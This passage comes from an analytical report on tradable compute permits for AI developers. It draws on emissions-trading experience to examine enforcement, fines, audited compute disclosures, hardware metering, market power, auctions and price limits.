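| 99% | $990 | $99,000 |

If detection is certain and the price doesn't fall before the deduction, cheating never pays. If detection is unlikely, the deduction hardly matters.

Every facility in the programme held enough allowances in 2021, according to EPA's *Progress Report*, and again in 2022, according to its *Program Compliance and Market Activity*. This is limited evidence of deterrence, because allowances were so plentiful that a plant had almost nothing to gain by cheating. EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) reports that the plants emitted 936,000 tons of sulphur dioxide in 2021, while the law allows 8.95 million tons a year. EPA also describes compliance as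 exceptionally high throughout the programme's history, which is stronger evidence because that history includes years when allowances were scarce.

The programme also limits nitrogen oxides from some of the same plants, but through maximum emission rates instead of tradable allowances. The same monitoring and penalty rules apply. A plant that can't meet its nitrogen limit may average its emissions with other plants or ask for a looser limit by showing that it can't comply. A plant short of sulphur allowances doesn't need an exemption, because it can buy more. Trading therefore probably does help compliance indirectly, because a regulator can more easily apply a harsh penalty without exceptions when every firm has a legal way to avoid it.

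### Fraud and smuggling

The EU's carbon market has a similar penalty. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, companies pay €100 for each tonne of emissions they fail to cover with allowances, a figure that rises with inflation, and the authorities publish their names. They still owe the missing allowances. Many plants calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn instead of metering their chimneys, and outside verifiers check the results.

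Compliance is high even among newcomers. Shipping companies had by the deadline surrendered over 99% of the allowances they owed for 2024, their first year in the market, according to a Commission report summarised in Agence Europe's *Emissions from energy and industry sectors have fallen by 50% since 2005*. They owed allowances for only 40% of their emissions that year, so compliance was cheaper than it will be later.

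The EU's worst frauds involved the allowances themselves. Around 2009, criminals bought allowances abroad free of value-added tax, resold them with the tax added and disappeared without paying it to the government, which cost member states billions of euros. In early 2011, hackers stole allowances from several national registries. Neither crime raised the cap, because a stolen allowance still covers only one tonne. But these losses happened because allowances could be traded, and fixed limits would have given criminals nothing to steal.

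In China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, power companies could report the measured carbon content of their coal instead of a high default value, so they saved money when a test understated the carbon. In 2022, the environment ministry accused several consulting firms of falsifying emissions data or helping power companies to do so. The maximum fine was 30,000 yuan, however large the violation. At 50 yuan a tonne, that is the price of allowances for 600 tonnes, while a large coal plant emits millions of tonnes a year.

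In February 2024, China's State Council sharply increased the penalties for noncompliance, data fraud and market manipulation, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*, a database run by an association of governments with an interest in carbon markets. A company that is short of allowances now faces a fine of five to ten times the market value of the missing allowances. If the fine is five times the price, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a shortage, but the penalty for false data matters more because a false report hides the shortage.

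Smuggling weakens limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The EU and the United States cap the supply by requiring producers and importers to hold transferable quotas. People who buy the gas to repair air conditioners need no quota, so a smuggler who gets a cylinder past customs can sell it easily, and the profit grows as the cap tightens. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that illegal imports into the EU in 2018 equalled about 16% of that year's quota.

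Smuggling of this kind doesn't appear in the compliance figures for quota holders. If developers A, B and C used exactly their 140 permits while an undeclared data centre used another 22 units, permit holders would be 100% compliant, but total use would be 16% over the cap.

| Scheme | How the authority measures use | Penalty for a shortage | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US sulphur dioxide | Continuous monitors | Automatic fine per ton, plus deduction | Few violations |
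| EU carbon | Measured or calculated emissions, checked by outside verifiers | €100 a tonne, plus the missing allowances | Tax fraud and theft |
| China carbon | Company data, including coal tests | Small fixed maximum, now a multiple of the price | Falsified data |
| HFC quotas | Production and import records | Varies by country | Smuggling |

All four schemes allow trading, so trading can't explain why some have better records than others. Measurement explains much of the difference, because power stations are much harder to hide than cylinders of gas. This isn't a controlled comparison, since courts, industries and prices also differ. But it agrees with Murphy and Stranlund's laboratory results, where stronger enforcement reduced violations far more than introducing trading did.

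### Compliance and emission cuts

A high compliance rate doesn't mean that a scheme has reduced emissions. With 200 permits in the three-developer example, every developer would comply without cutting anything. With 140 permits and an expected fine of 10, all three broke the rules but still made half of the intended cut.

To measure how much a permit market cuts emissions, researchers have to estimate what firms would have emitted without it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 such studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes, covering both taxes and permit markets. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

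The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* credits the EU market with a much larger fall than these figures, about half since 2005. Like Christoph's figure of 47%, that before-and-after comparison includes reductions from other causes. If compute use grew more slowly after an AI authority introduced permits, the authority would likewise have to work out how much of the slowdown was due to a chip shortage or weak demand.

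### How compute disclosures would work

AI regulators have nothing comparable to the monitors on power stations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's voluntary testing system, and finds that all three have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

The AI Futures Project wants to change this with verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes them as regular, externally audited reports by AI companies on how they use their compute. Larsen and Dean set out the procedure in four steps.

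The company starts by logging every job on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For a research job, the entry also includes the code, the data and links to any other jobs that the research job launched. For a customer's query, it includes the model, the amount of text and whether the company later uses the exchange for training. If an agreement with the customer forbids the company to keep the conversation, the log leaves it out.

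Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The company must also estimate how much of its compute is idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or new equipment that isn't running yet. In Larsen and Dean's example, idle chips make up 7% of the total, nearly half of what a 15% limit on capabilities research would allow, so auditors would need to check that they really are idle.

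The company then publishes its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in this group, the sample would include at least one of them 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If they used 2%, the chance would be only 45%. A mislabelled project in the sample might still go unnoticed if its description was misleading.

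Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland divides this into checking that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and checking that it has no hidden compute elsewhere. Even a perfect audit of the company's logs would not accomplish the second task, because the logs could omit a data centre. China's falsified coal tests were a failure of the first kind of check, and HFC smuggling evades the second.

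Lifland, who has medium confidence in the case for disclosures, argues that if an authority delayed only training runs, companies would keep improving their algorithms, and capabilities could jump once it allowed a large run. To prevent this, a permit scheme would also have to measure research compute.

Counting rules can also discourage safety work. If safety tests used up permits, for example, a developer could save money by testing less, but exempting them would give it a reason to describe other work as testing. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for standards that are practical, hard to game and do not penalise responsible risk management.

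### What a 6% error would mean

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% despite these incentives. They also say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

Their summary of the claim doesn't specify what the 6% is a share of, which makes a large difference. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and holds permits to use 150 of them, or 15%, for capabilities research. If permits cost $1 million each, the two most natural readings give these results:

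| What the 6% is a share of | Research the company could conceal | True research compute | Excess over its permits | Value of the permits it avoids buying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All its compute | 60 units | 210 units | 40% | $60 million |
| Its permitted research compute | 9 units | 159 units | 6% | $9 million |

On the first reading, a 15% limit would in practice be a 21% limit. In Gan's model of AI progress, a 15% limit lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 25.4, while a 21% limit lengthens it to 23.2, so the error would remove about 30% of the added time.

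An error of six percentage points might be acceptable if the aim were only to confirm that a company had slowed down. Larsen and Dean's example company reduces its capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, and the error could not hide a failure to make most of that cut. A permit market needs more precise accounts, because each unit has a price. To be sure that no company used more than 15% of its compute for this research, the authority would have to cap measured use at 9%. An honest company would then lose 40% of the research compute it had paid for.

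The error estimate also assumes competent and independent auditors. China's experience shows the risk of using consultants who depend on the companies they check. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used credits paid for by OpenAI to investigate the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigation used $400,000 worth of computation. An authority could avoid this dependence by paying auditors with revenue from permit auctions or a levy on all developers.

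### What hardware can measure

Meters in the hardware would leave less to the auditor's judgement. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI compute by how close they are to use:

| Readiness | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Available now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections, suspending cloud customers |
| Near-term | Checking chips' locations by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
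| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. Ansari calls these records the most immediately available source of data, but they don't cover developers that own their data centres, and no single provider can see what a customer uses elsewhere. Power monitoring can detect a large cluster of chips but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

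Software can use such data to guess what a cluster is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. No one has systematically tested them on operators who try to disguise their work. Even without disguise, 95% accuracy may produce too many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It will flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs, so half of its alarms will be false. An inspector could investigate the flagged jobs, but an authority could hardly impose automatic fines on this evidence.

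A permit scheme would ideally measure compute with a tamper-resistant counter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but its counters are for debugging, and the chip's own firmware can access them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, over a chip with 80 billion. The blocks would use less than 0.5% of the chip's transistors, so the main obstacle is time rather than space on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in all. Older chips without tamper-resistant counters would remain in use for some of that period.

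Checks from outside the chip could be ready sooner. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether the current a chip draws can be used to confirm what its operator claims to be running. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would tap the network connections of AI servers and repeat computations in a secure environment to check whether the results match. The inspector would receive only a disclosure in a format agreed beforehand, so the developer could keep its other secrets.

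The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks inspectors can verify the amount of compute and its division between training and inference, either now or in the near future. Its *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. Experts disagree much more about how hard it would be to build hardware that rival states could trust. The most optimistic estimate is two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it can't be done. IFP, an American think tank, recommends government research programmes and the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that the technology has yet to be demonstrated at full scale.

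Differences in trust explain much of this disagreement. A cooperative company can give an auditor its logs today, but a state that suspects a rival of cheating needs evidence that the rival can't forge. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed shut. A permit scheme needs better measurement than a complete shutdown would, because it lets data centres keep running within a limit.

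### Fines in current AI law

Current AI laws don't require compute permits, but their fines indicate how large a penalty legislators have so far been willing to impose. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

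No one knows what a compute permit would cost, but its price can be compared with the cost of computing. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million at $2 an hour. The $1 million permit in the earlier example would add 7% to this cost. A tight cap could push the permit price much higher, perhaps to as much as the computing itself costs.

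Suppose a developer is 100 permits short, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The last two columns give the annual turnover it would need for the EU's maximum fine to deter it:

| Permit price | Value of the missing permits | Turnover needed if detection is certain | Turnover needed if detection is 10% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $100 million | $3.3 billion | $33 billion |
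| $14 million | $1.4 billion | $47 billion | $467 billion |

The EU's maximum fine could therefore deter a large company if permits were cheap or detection was likely. It would have less effect on a new developer with little revenue and wealthy investors. California's maximum fine would be far too low if the whole shortage counted as one violation. If each missing permit were a separate violation, the fine would rise to $100 million, which would be enough to deter a developer at the lower permit price only if detection were certain.

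The EU's 3% is also a maximum, and officials must prove a violation before deciding on the amount, whereas American power companies owe a fixed sum for every excess ton. Once a fine reaches this maximum, it has the same weakness as the flat fine in the earlier example, because the developer could sell all its permits and keep training at no extra penalty.

Larsen and Dean want false compute disclosures to carry real liability. They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks and later move them to financial reports. The law firm Bracewell reports in *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026) that the enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission promised in October to act against inaccurate AI disclosures. However, his stated concern was whether investors know what they are buying. A company that understated its research compute might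 mislead a permit authority without harming its shareholders, who could even profit from the deception.

An authority could also copy the Acid Rain Program and deduct the missing permits from the developer's next allocation. If algorithms improved threefold in a year, a developer could do three times as much with a permit next year as with one today, so it would give up more than it took. It might still accept the deduction if the extra compute let it finish a crucial model before its competitors. Suspending its access to cloud computing, which Ansari considers feasible now, would be harder to treat as a business expense. But the largest developers could keep training on their own chips.

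## Liquidity and prices when there are few traders

Accurate meters and adequate fines can make developers hold enough permits, but trading saves money only if permits reach the developers that need them most. In the three-developer example, A bought ten permits at a price that nobody could influence, an assumption that is hard to defend in a market with three traders.

### Few trades and powerful traders

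Liquidity is how readily traders can buy or sell permits without moving the price much. Market power is one trader's ability to move the price in its favor by changing how much it buys or sells. A market can have few trades even when no trader is dominant. In the early 1980s, sewage works and paper mills on the Fox River in Wisconsin could trade rights to discharge waste. The expected savings were large, but Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, reports only one documented trade.

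A lack of trades is harmless if developers already hold the right number of permits, as A, B and C would if they started with 80, 40 and 20. Under the original allocation of 70, 42 and 28, B gains only 2 from trading, so it would drop out if finding a partner and negotiating cost more than 2. A would then buy nine permits from C at a price of 21, and the cuts would cost 603 instead of 600.

Prices are also less stable when there are few traders. Suppose A cancels a training run and its unrestricted use falls from 100 units to 60. The three developers then have to cut 20 units between them instead of 60, and the permit price drops from 20 to 6.7. If A's unrestricted use rose to 130 instead, the price would climb to 30. In a market with a hundred copies of each developer, the cancelled run would lower the price only to 19.87. With only three developers, one that was planning a training run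 a year ahead would also have to guess what its competitors were planning.

### How compute is divided among developers

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers had at the end of 2025, measured by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. About 16 million were probably in operation worldwide. The five developers with the most compute used less than half of them:

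| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents | Rough share of the five's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 | 30% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 27% |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | 16% |
| Meta's frontier AI laboratory | About 1 | 16% |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | 10% |

Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because they are based on a guess that each laboratory uses about half of its parent company's compute.

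The concentration of a permit market would depend on what the scheme covers. If it covered all AI compute, OpenAI would need 10% to 15% of the permits, and cloud companies and smaller developers would also trade. If it covered only the largest training runs, as Christoph proposes, these five might account for most of the market, and the largest two for more than half of the permits. Even a broad market could become concentrated, because OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year while the world's has been tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and both kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have 40% within two and a half years.

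### When one developer can move the price

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market in which one firm can influence the permit price and all the others take it as given. In the three-developer example, suppose that A knows its purchases affect the price. If it buys x permits, B and C have to cut 30 + x units between them, so the price is (30 + x)/2. Each additional permit that A buys makes all its permits more expensive. Its total bill is

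(30 − x)²/2 + x(30 + x)/2,

which is lowest when x is 7.5. A therefore buys 7.5 permits instead of 10, and the price falls from 20 to 18.75. A saves 6.25, while B loses 1.7 and C loses 9.2. The cuts cost 604.7 in total instead of 600, so A's market power wastes only about 6% of the 84 that trading saves.

The damage can be much greater with other allocations. In the table, B and C share whatever A does not receive:

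| Permits A receives | A's trade | Price | A's cut | Total cost of cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Buys 60 | 10 | 40 | 900 |
| 70 | Buys 7.5 | 18.75 | 22.5 | 604.7 |
| 80 | None | 20 | 20 | 600 |
| 110 | Sells 22.5 | 23.75 | 12.5 | 642.2 |
| 140 | Sells 45 | 27.5 | 5 | 768.8 |

A always trades three-quarters as many permits as it would in a competitive market. The total cost is lowest when A receives the 80 permits it would use in a competitive market, because it then has no reason to trade. This is Hahn's main result, and it makes the independence property much less useful politically, because legislators can no longer choose who gets free permits without affecting the total cost. When A receives all the permits or none, the total cost is higher than the 684 it would cost to order every developer to cut by 30%.

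A powerful seller may even leave permits unused. If C received all 140 permits and could set the price, it would do best to sell only 80 at 40 each, keep 40 for its own use and leave 20 idle. C would gain 3,200, compared with 2,200 if it took the price as given, and the cuts would cost the other two developers 1,600. Total compute would fall to 120 units, which an authority concerned about safety might accept.

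Hahn's model has only one powerful firm, but AI might have several. Montero gives an example with two equally large firms, one of which starts with all the permits it could use and the other with none, and a group of small firms whose combined size equals that of one large firm. The large seller sells less to keep the price up, and the large buyer buys less to keep it down. These effects cancel out, so the price is exactly at the competitive level, but the two firms trade only half as many permits as they should and the cuts cost 17% more than necessary. An authority that looked only at the price would miss this problem. If the small firms almost disappeared, the model would predict almost no trade, which Montero considers unrealistic because the two large firms could negotiate directly.

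The American sulphur dioxide market is somewhat reassuring. Four companies received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999, but two studies that Montero reviews found no sign of market power. The four were heavy buyers from 2000 onwards, and some also sold large numbers of permits, which a buyer trying to hold prices down would not do. However, neither study was a formal test of market power, because neither compared prices with the companies' marginal costs.

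In an international scheme, governments could have market power even if no company did. Montero points out that a country could raise the world price by taxing permit exports, or lower it by subsidising technologies that reduce its companies' demand for permits. A government that hosted several leading AI developers could lower the price of compute permits by funding research into more efficient training.

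### Keeping permits from a competitor

A developer might also use permits to hurt its competitors. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) extends Hahn's model to firms that also compete to sell a product. A large firm can make production more expensive for its competitors by buying more permits or selling fewer.

A buyer's wish to hurt its competitors can make Hahn's problem better or worse. Suppose A gains 5 from every permit B and C give up, because their models are then less competitive. A buys ten permits, the efficient number, because its wish to hurt its competitors cancels out its wish to keep the price low. If it gains 20 per permit, it buys 17.5, the price rises to 23.75 and the cuts cost 642.2. C's use falls to 16.25 units, compared with 20 in a competitive market. If A gained more than 45 per permit, it would buy permits it did not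 intend to use.

Montero doubts that this motive would be visible in trading data. In his numerical example, a large firm with power over both the permit price and the product price trades exactly as many permits as Hahn's model predicts. Selling permits helps the firm's competitors produce more, which is a reason to sell fewer. But competitors need more permits as they expand, so the permit price falls less when the firm sells. The firm also restricts its own output to raise the product price, which frees some of its permits. These effects cancel exactly only because of the numbers he chose, but an inspector still could not safely infer a developer's motives from how many permits it bought.

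A race probably makes exclusion more attractive, because delaying a competitor by a few months could decide who wins, whereas in an ordinary market a competitor's higher costs might let A raise its prices a little. However, A can delay only competitors that need permits, so a rival outside the scheme would benefit from A's spending.

Sellers could also refuse to supply a competitor. If B and C both refused to sell to A, the cost of the cuts would return to 684, or to 675 if B and C still traded with each other. If only C refused, A would buy six permits from B at 24 each and pay 32 more in total than in a competitive market. C would give up a gain of 32, and B would collect an extra 16. C would do this only if it cared a great deal about slowing A down, or if it had an understanding with B.

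Developers sometimes supply their competitors. According to Epoch AI, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But xAI was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, so it could replace the chips it gave up. Under a fixed cap, a seller could not replace its permits so easily.

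In laboratory markets where one dominant firm traded with several small ones, the dominant firm repeatedly manipulated permit trading to lower its own costs. When the firms also sold a product, it used permits to exclude competitors as well. But prices quickly became competitive in Murphy and Stranlund's eight-person markets, where no participant was dominant and cheating was impossible. Having few traders may therefore matter less than having one that is much larger than the rest.

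Thin trading can distort other markets even if nobody dominates the permit market. Southern California's RECLAIM scheme capped nitrogen oxides, and power companies received nearly a quarter of the permits. In 2000, during the state's electricity crisis, permit prices varied widely from one deal to the next. A 2008 study by Kolstad and Wolak, which Montero reviews, found that generators used above-average permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify higher bids in the electricity market. Even a small permit trader could do this if the market was thin enough for high and low prices to exist side by side and a regulator might ask about its costs. Montero is not fully convinced, because a company that always paid the highest prices would have trouble explaining why. He suggests that generators may simply have bargained badly in their rush to sell electricity. An AI developer that billed a government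 for its costs could have a similar reason to prefer expensive permits.

### Auctions

An authority can make a market more active by selling permits itself. Hahn (1981) studied permits for sulphur oxides in Los Angeles in his doctoral thesis, where the largest source might have had 40% of the market. If the authority gave each firm the permits it was likely to end up with, nobody would trade and no reliable price would emerge. If it based allocations on past emissions, the largest firm might dominate the trading. One of his suggestions was to give every firm 80% or 90% of its expected needs and auction the rest, so that every firm would be a buyer.

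In the three-developer example, giving out permits for 90% of each developer's competitive use leaves 14 to auction. If everyone bid honestly, A would buy eight. If A alone bid strategically, it would buy six, the price would be 19 and the cuts would cost 603. Auctioning all 140 permits would work much worse, because A would be buying every permit it used and would gain more from a low price. A would buy 60 permits instead of 80, the price would fall to 10 and the cuts would cost 900. The authority would collect 1,400 instead of 2,800.

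Montero proposes to remove this temptation with rebates, so that each firm pays only what its presence costs the others, as judged from their bids. Without A, the 140 permits would be enough for B and C, and neither would have to cut anything. With A in the auction and everyone bidding honestly, B and C each cut 20 units, at a combined cost of 400. A would therefore pay 400 for its 80 permits. Those permits would cost 1,600 at the auction price of 20, so A gets a rebate of 1,200. A gains nothing by bidding less than its true value, because the bids of B and C determine what it pays for any given number of permits.

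He applied this auction to a simulation of two sewage works and three pulp and paper mills on Chile's Bio-Bío River. A market of the largest AI developers would have about as many traders. A uniform standard would cost the five $11.7 million a year. With the auction, they would spend $3.8 million on cutting pollution and $2.5 million on permits, and the authority could return most of the permit money in further refunds. One mill would still pay more than under the uniform standard. The simulation used estimated costs and assumed perfect compliance, so it shows what the design could achieve rather than how real companies would bid.

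Auctions also prevent developers from refusing to sell to a particular competitor, at least for the permits that the authority holds.

### Saving permits for later

Banking steadies prices and lets a developer that cannot find a seller use permits it saved earlier. But banking affects powerful buyers and powerful sellers differently.

Montero reports a simulation of a scheme that starts with a generous stock of permits and then tightens. A large firm and a group of small ones have the same costs, but one side owns the whole stock. If the small firms own it, the large firm can push the initial price only 4% below the competitive level, and total costs rise by 7%. The small firms know that the large one will need more permits later, so they hold on to theirs instead of selling cheaply. If the large firm owns the stock, it sells slowly, which raises the initial price to 55% above the competitive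 level and increases total costs by 28%. Banking would therefore weaken a developer like A, which needs to buy, but strengthen one that started with more permits than it needed.

Banking permits is riskier for compute than for carbon, because as algorithms improve, the compute covered by a saved permit can produce a more capable model. Developers could have a strong reason to hoard permits, which would leave fewer for sale now and allow a sudden increase in compute later. An authority could make saved permits lose value at roughly the rate at which algorithms improve, but it would have to estimate that rate.

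### Limits on the price

A price floor guards against a glut of permits like the early one in the EU's carbon market. An authority could refuse to auction permits below a minimum price, or offer to buy them back at that price. Suppose the floor is 10 and A's cancelled training run would otherwise lower the price to 6.7. Each developer cuts 10 units instead of 6.7, and the authority withdraws 10 permits, so total use falls to 130 units. A floor also limits how far a large buyer can push the price down. In the original example, a floor of 19 would lead A to buy 8 permits instead of 7.5 and reduce the total cost from 604.7 to 603.

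A price ceiling guards against a shortage. If the cost of cutting doubled, a ceiling of 30 would stop the price from reaching 40. The authority would sell 15 extra permits and total use would reach 155 units. Developers would face less risk, and A could not price its competitors out of the market because they could always buy from the authority at 30. But the ceiling would allow extra compute when developers wanted it most, perhaps in the middle of a race. If developers could bank permits, they might also buy from the authority early to loosen the cap in later years.

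Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* shows that it is better to fix the quantity when marginal harm rises faster than the marginal cost of cutting, and the price when it rises more slowly. In an example where cutting compute costs twice as much as the authority expected, a tax of 20 per unit leads to cuts of 30 units at a cost of 300, while a cap requires cuts of 60 units at a cost of 1,200. If each unit of compute does harm worth 20, the additional 30 units cost 900 to cut but prevent only 600 of harm, so the tax is better. If harm instead starts at 20 for the first unit above the cap and rises by 2 with each further unit, cutting those 30 units prevents about 1,500 of harm, and the cap is better. The two instruments tie when harm rises by two-thirds per unit, the same rate at which the marginal cost of cutting rises in this example.

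For AI, the rule favours a cap if danger increases sharply beyond some amount of compute, and a tax if each additional training run adds about the same risk. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Having few traders strengthens the case for a tax, because a developer cannot lower a tax rate by buying less. A permit market with a price floor and ceiling is a compromise between a cap and a tax, and works more like a tax the closer the floor is to the ceiling.

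### Market makers

A market maker is a trader that always offers both to buy and to sell, and profits from the difference between its two prices. A market maker would help a developer that needed permits at short notice, but it would not stop A from holding back purchases to lower the price.

A private market maker might also lose money in such a small market. A developer that has just cancelled a large training run knows that the permit price is about to fall, and could sell to the market maker before anyone else finds out. To protect itself, the market maker would have to buy at lower prices and sell at higher ones, which would discourage trading. An authority could act as the market maker and accept some losses, or it could collect offers from all developers and match them at a single price on fixed dates. Fixed dates would bring buyers and sellers together, but a developer that ran short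 of permits would have to wait for the next date.

### Futures on compute prices

Financial companies are already trying to create a market in computing capacity. The price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip fell from $8 an hour in early 2024 to less than $2 in late 2025, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. Both developers and cloud companies want protection against such swings. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced contracts that would follow the rental prices of the H100 and Nvidia's newer B200. Each would represent a month's rent for one chip. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours, so a developer would need roughly 9,600 contracts to cover it. If the rent rose by $1 an hour, the contracts would pay about $7 million towards the higher bill.

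CME planned to start trading on 5 October but did not receive approval in time. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had asked for public comments on price manipulation and other risks. In November it extended its review by at least 60 days, according to UDN's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Trading in the United States will therefore start in early 2027 at the earliest. In Europe, Compute Desk (2026), a company that publishes chip-rental price indexes, announced on 3 December that futures based on four of its indexes were available on a trading venue regulated in Cyprus. Only professional members can trade them, and the announcement gives no trading volumes.

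These markets face some of the same problems as a permit market. UDN reports that the CFTC has raised concerns about manipulation, because rental prices are opaque and a few suppliers control them. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* questions whether compute is standardised enough to trade like a commodity, especially as chips lose value quickly when new ones appear. An hour on an H100 is no substitute for an hour on a B200, so CME planned separate contracts.

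Even a successful futures market would not create a market in permits. The contracts in Cyprus pay out in cash, so a developer that holds one receives money if rents rise but gains no right to use compute. The number of contracts also doesn't limit how many operations anyone performs. A compute permit would be simpler to standardise, because 10^25 operations count the same on any chip, but its value would depend on the cap and on how strictly the authority enforced it.

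Compute futures could be a poor hedge against rising permit prices. If the authority tightened its cap, permits would become more expensive, but some chips would stand idle and their owners would probably charge less rent. A developer that had bought compute futures would then lose money on them just as its permit bill rose. It would need permit futures instead, and those require an active permit market with a price that a few large developers cannot easily manipulate.

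## What happens to price and coverage when developers or states stay out

If one of the three developers stays out of the permit scheme, total compute goes up. The permit price can rise or fall, depending on whether that developer would have bought or sold permits.

### Which developer leaves

If a developer leaves with its permits, the cap on the remaining developers shrinks by the number of permits it took. The developer that left goes back to using as much compute as it wants.

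If C leaves, A and B hold 112 permits and would use 160 units without a limit. They have to cut 24 units each, so the price rises from 20 to 24. A can now buy only from B, and trade falls from 10 permits to 6. If A leaves, B and C hold 70 permits and would use 100 units. They cut 15 units each and the price falls to 15.

| Who is out | Permits in the market | Price | Permits traded | Total use, including the leaver |
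| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 140 | 20 | 10 | 140 |
| C | 112 | 24 | 6 | 152 |
| B | 98 | 21 | 9 | 158 |
| A | 70 | 15 | 3 | 170 |

Without trade, the last cut would cost A 30, B 18 and C 12. Because costs rise at the same rate for all three, the market price is the average of these figures for whoever takes part. The price therefore falls if A leaves and rises if B or C leaves. This makes it a poor guide to the damage, since A's exit adds 30 units of compute and C's adds only 12.

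These results depend on the authority cancelling the leaver's permits. If C left and its 28 permits stayed in the market, total use would reach 180, as in the earlier case where C sold all its permits and nobody could punish it. If A left and its 70 permits stayed in the market, B and C would have more permits than they could use, and the price would be zero.

An exit also moves money between the remaining members. When C leaves, A's total bill rises from 400 to 432, but B's falls from 160 to 144 because it has lost a competing seller. When A leaves, C's bill rises from 40 to 67.5 because C has lost its main buyer.

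An exit can also reduce compliance. If the expected fine is 20 for each unit without a permit, nobody will pay 24 for a permit. After C leaves, A and B therefore each cut 20 units instead of 24. Together they use 120 units, 8 more than their 112 permits cover, and total use is 160. A fine set as a multiple of the permit price would prevent this. If A leaves instead, permits cost only 15, so B and C comply fully, but total use is the highest in the table.

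Developer A has the most to gain from leaving, since it pays 400 of the scheme's total cost of 600. One exit can also encourage another. C's departure adds 32 to A's bill, and if A then left too, B would have nobody to trade with and total use would be 182 units.

### Kyoto without the United States

In March 2001, President George W. Bush's administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which removed the United States, the largest expected buyer, from the planned market in emission allowances. Several groups of economists modelled what would happen to the market.

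Löschel and Zhang (2002), in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation*, used an energy model to give each region of the industrialised world a cost curve, in which the cost of the last tonne cut is α × (tonnes cut)^β. For the United States, α is 0.02 and β is 1.427, with cuts in millions of tonnes of carbon. The US target required a cut of 514 million tonnes, and making all of it at home would have raised the cost of the last tonne to $148. With every country in the market, the calculated price was $41. At that price, the United States would have cut about 209 million tonnes itself and bought allowances for the other 305 million, more than 60% of all the allowances sold.

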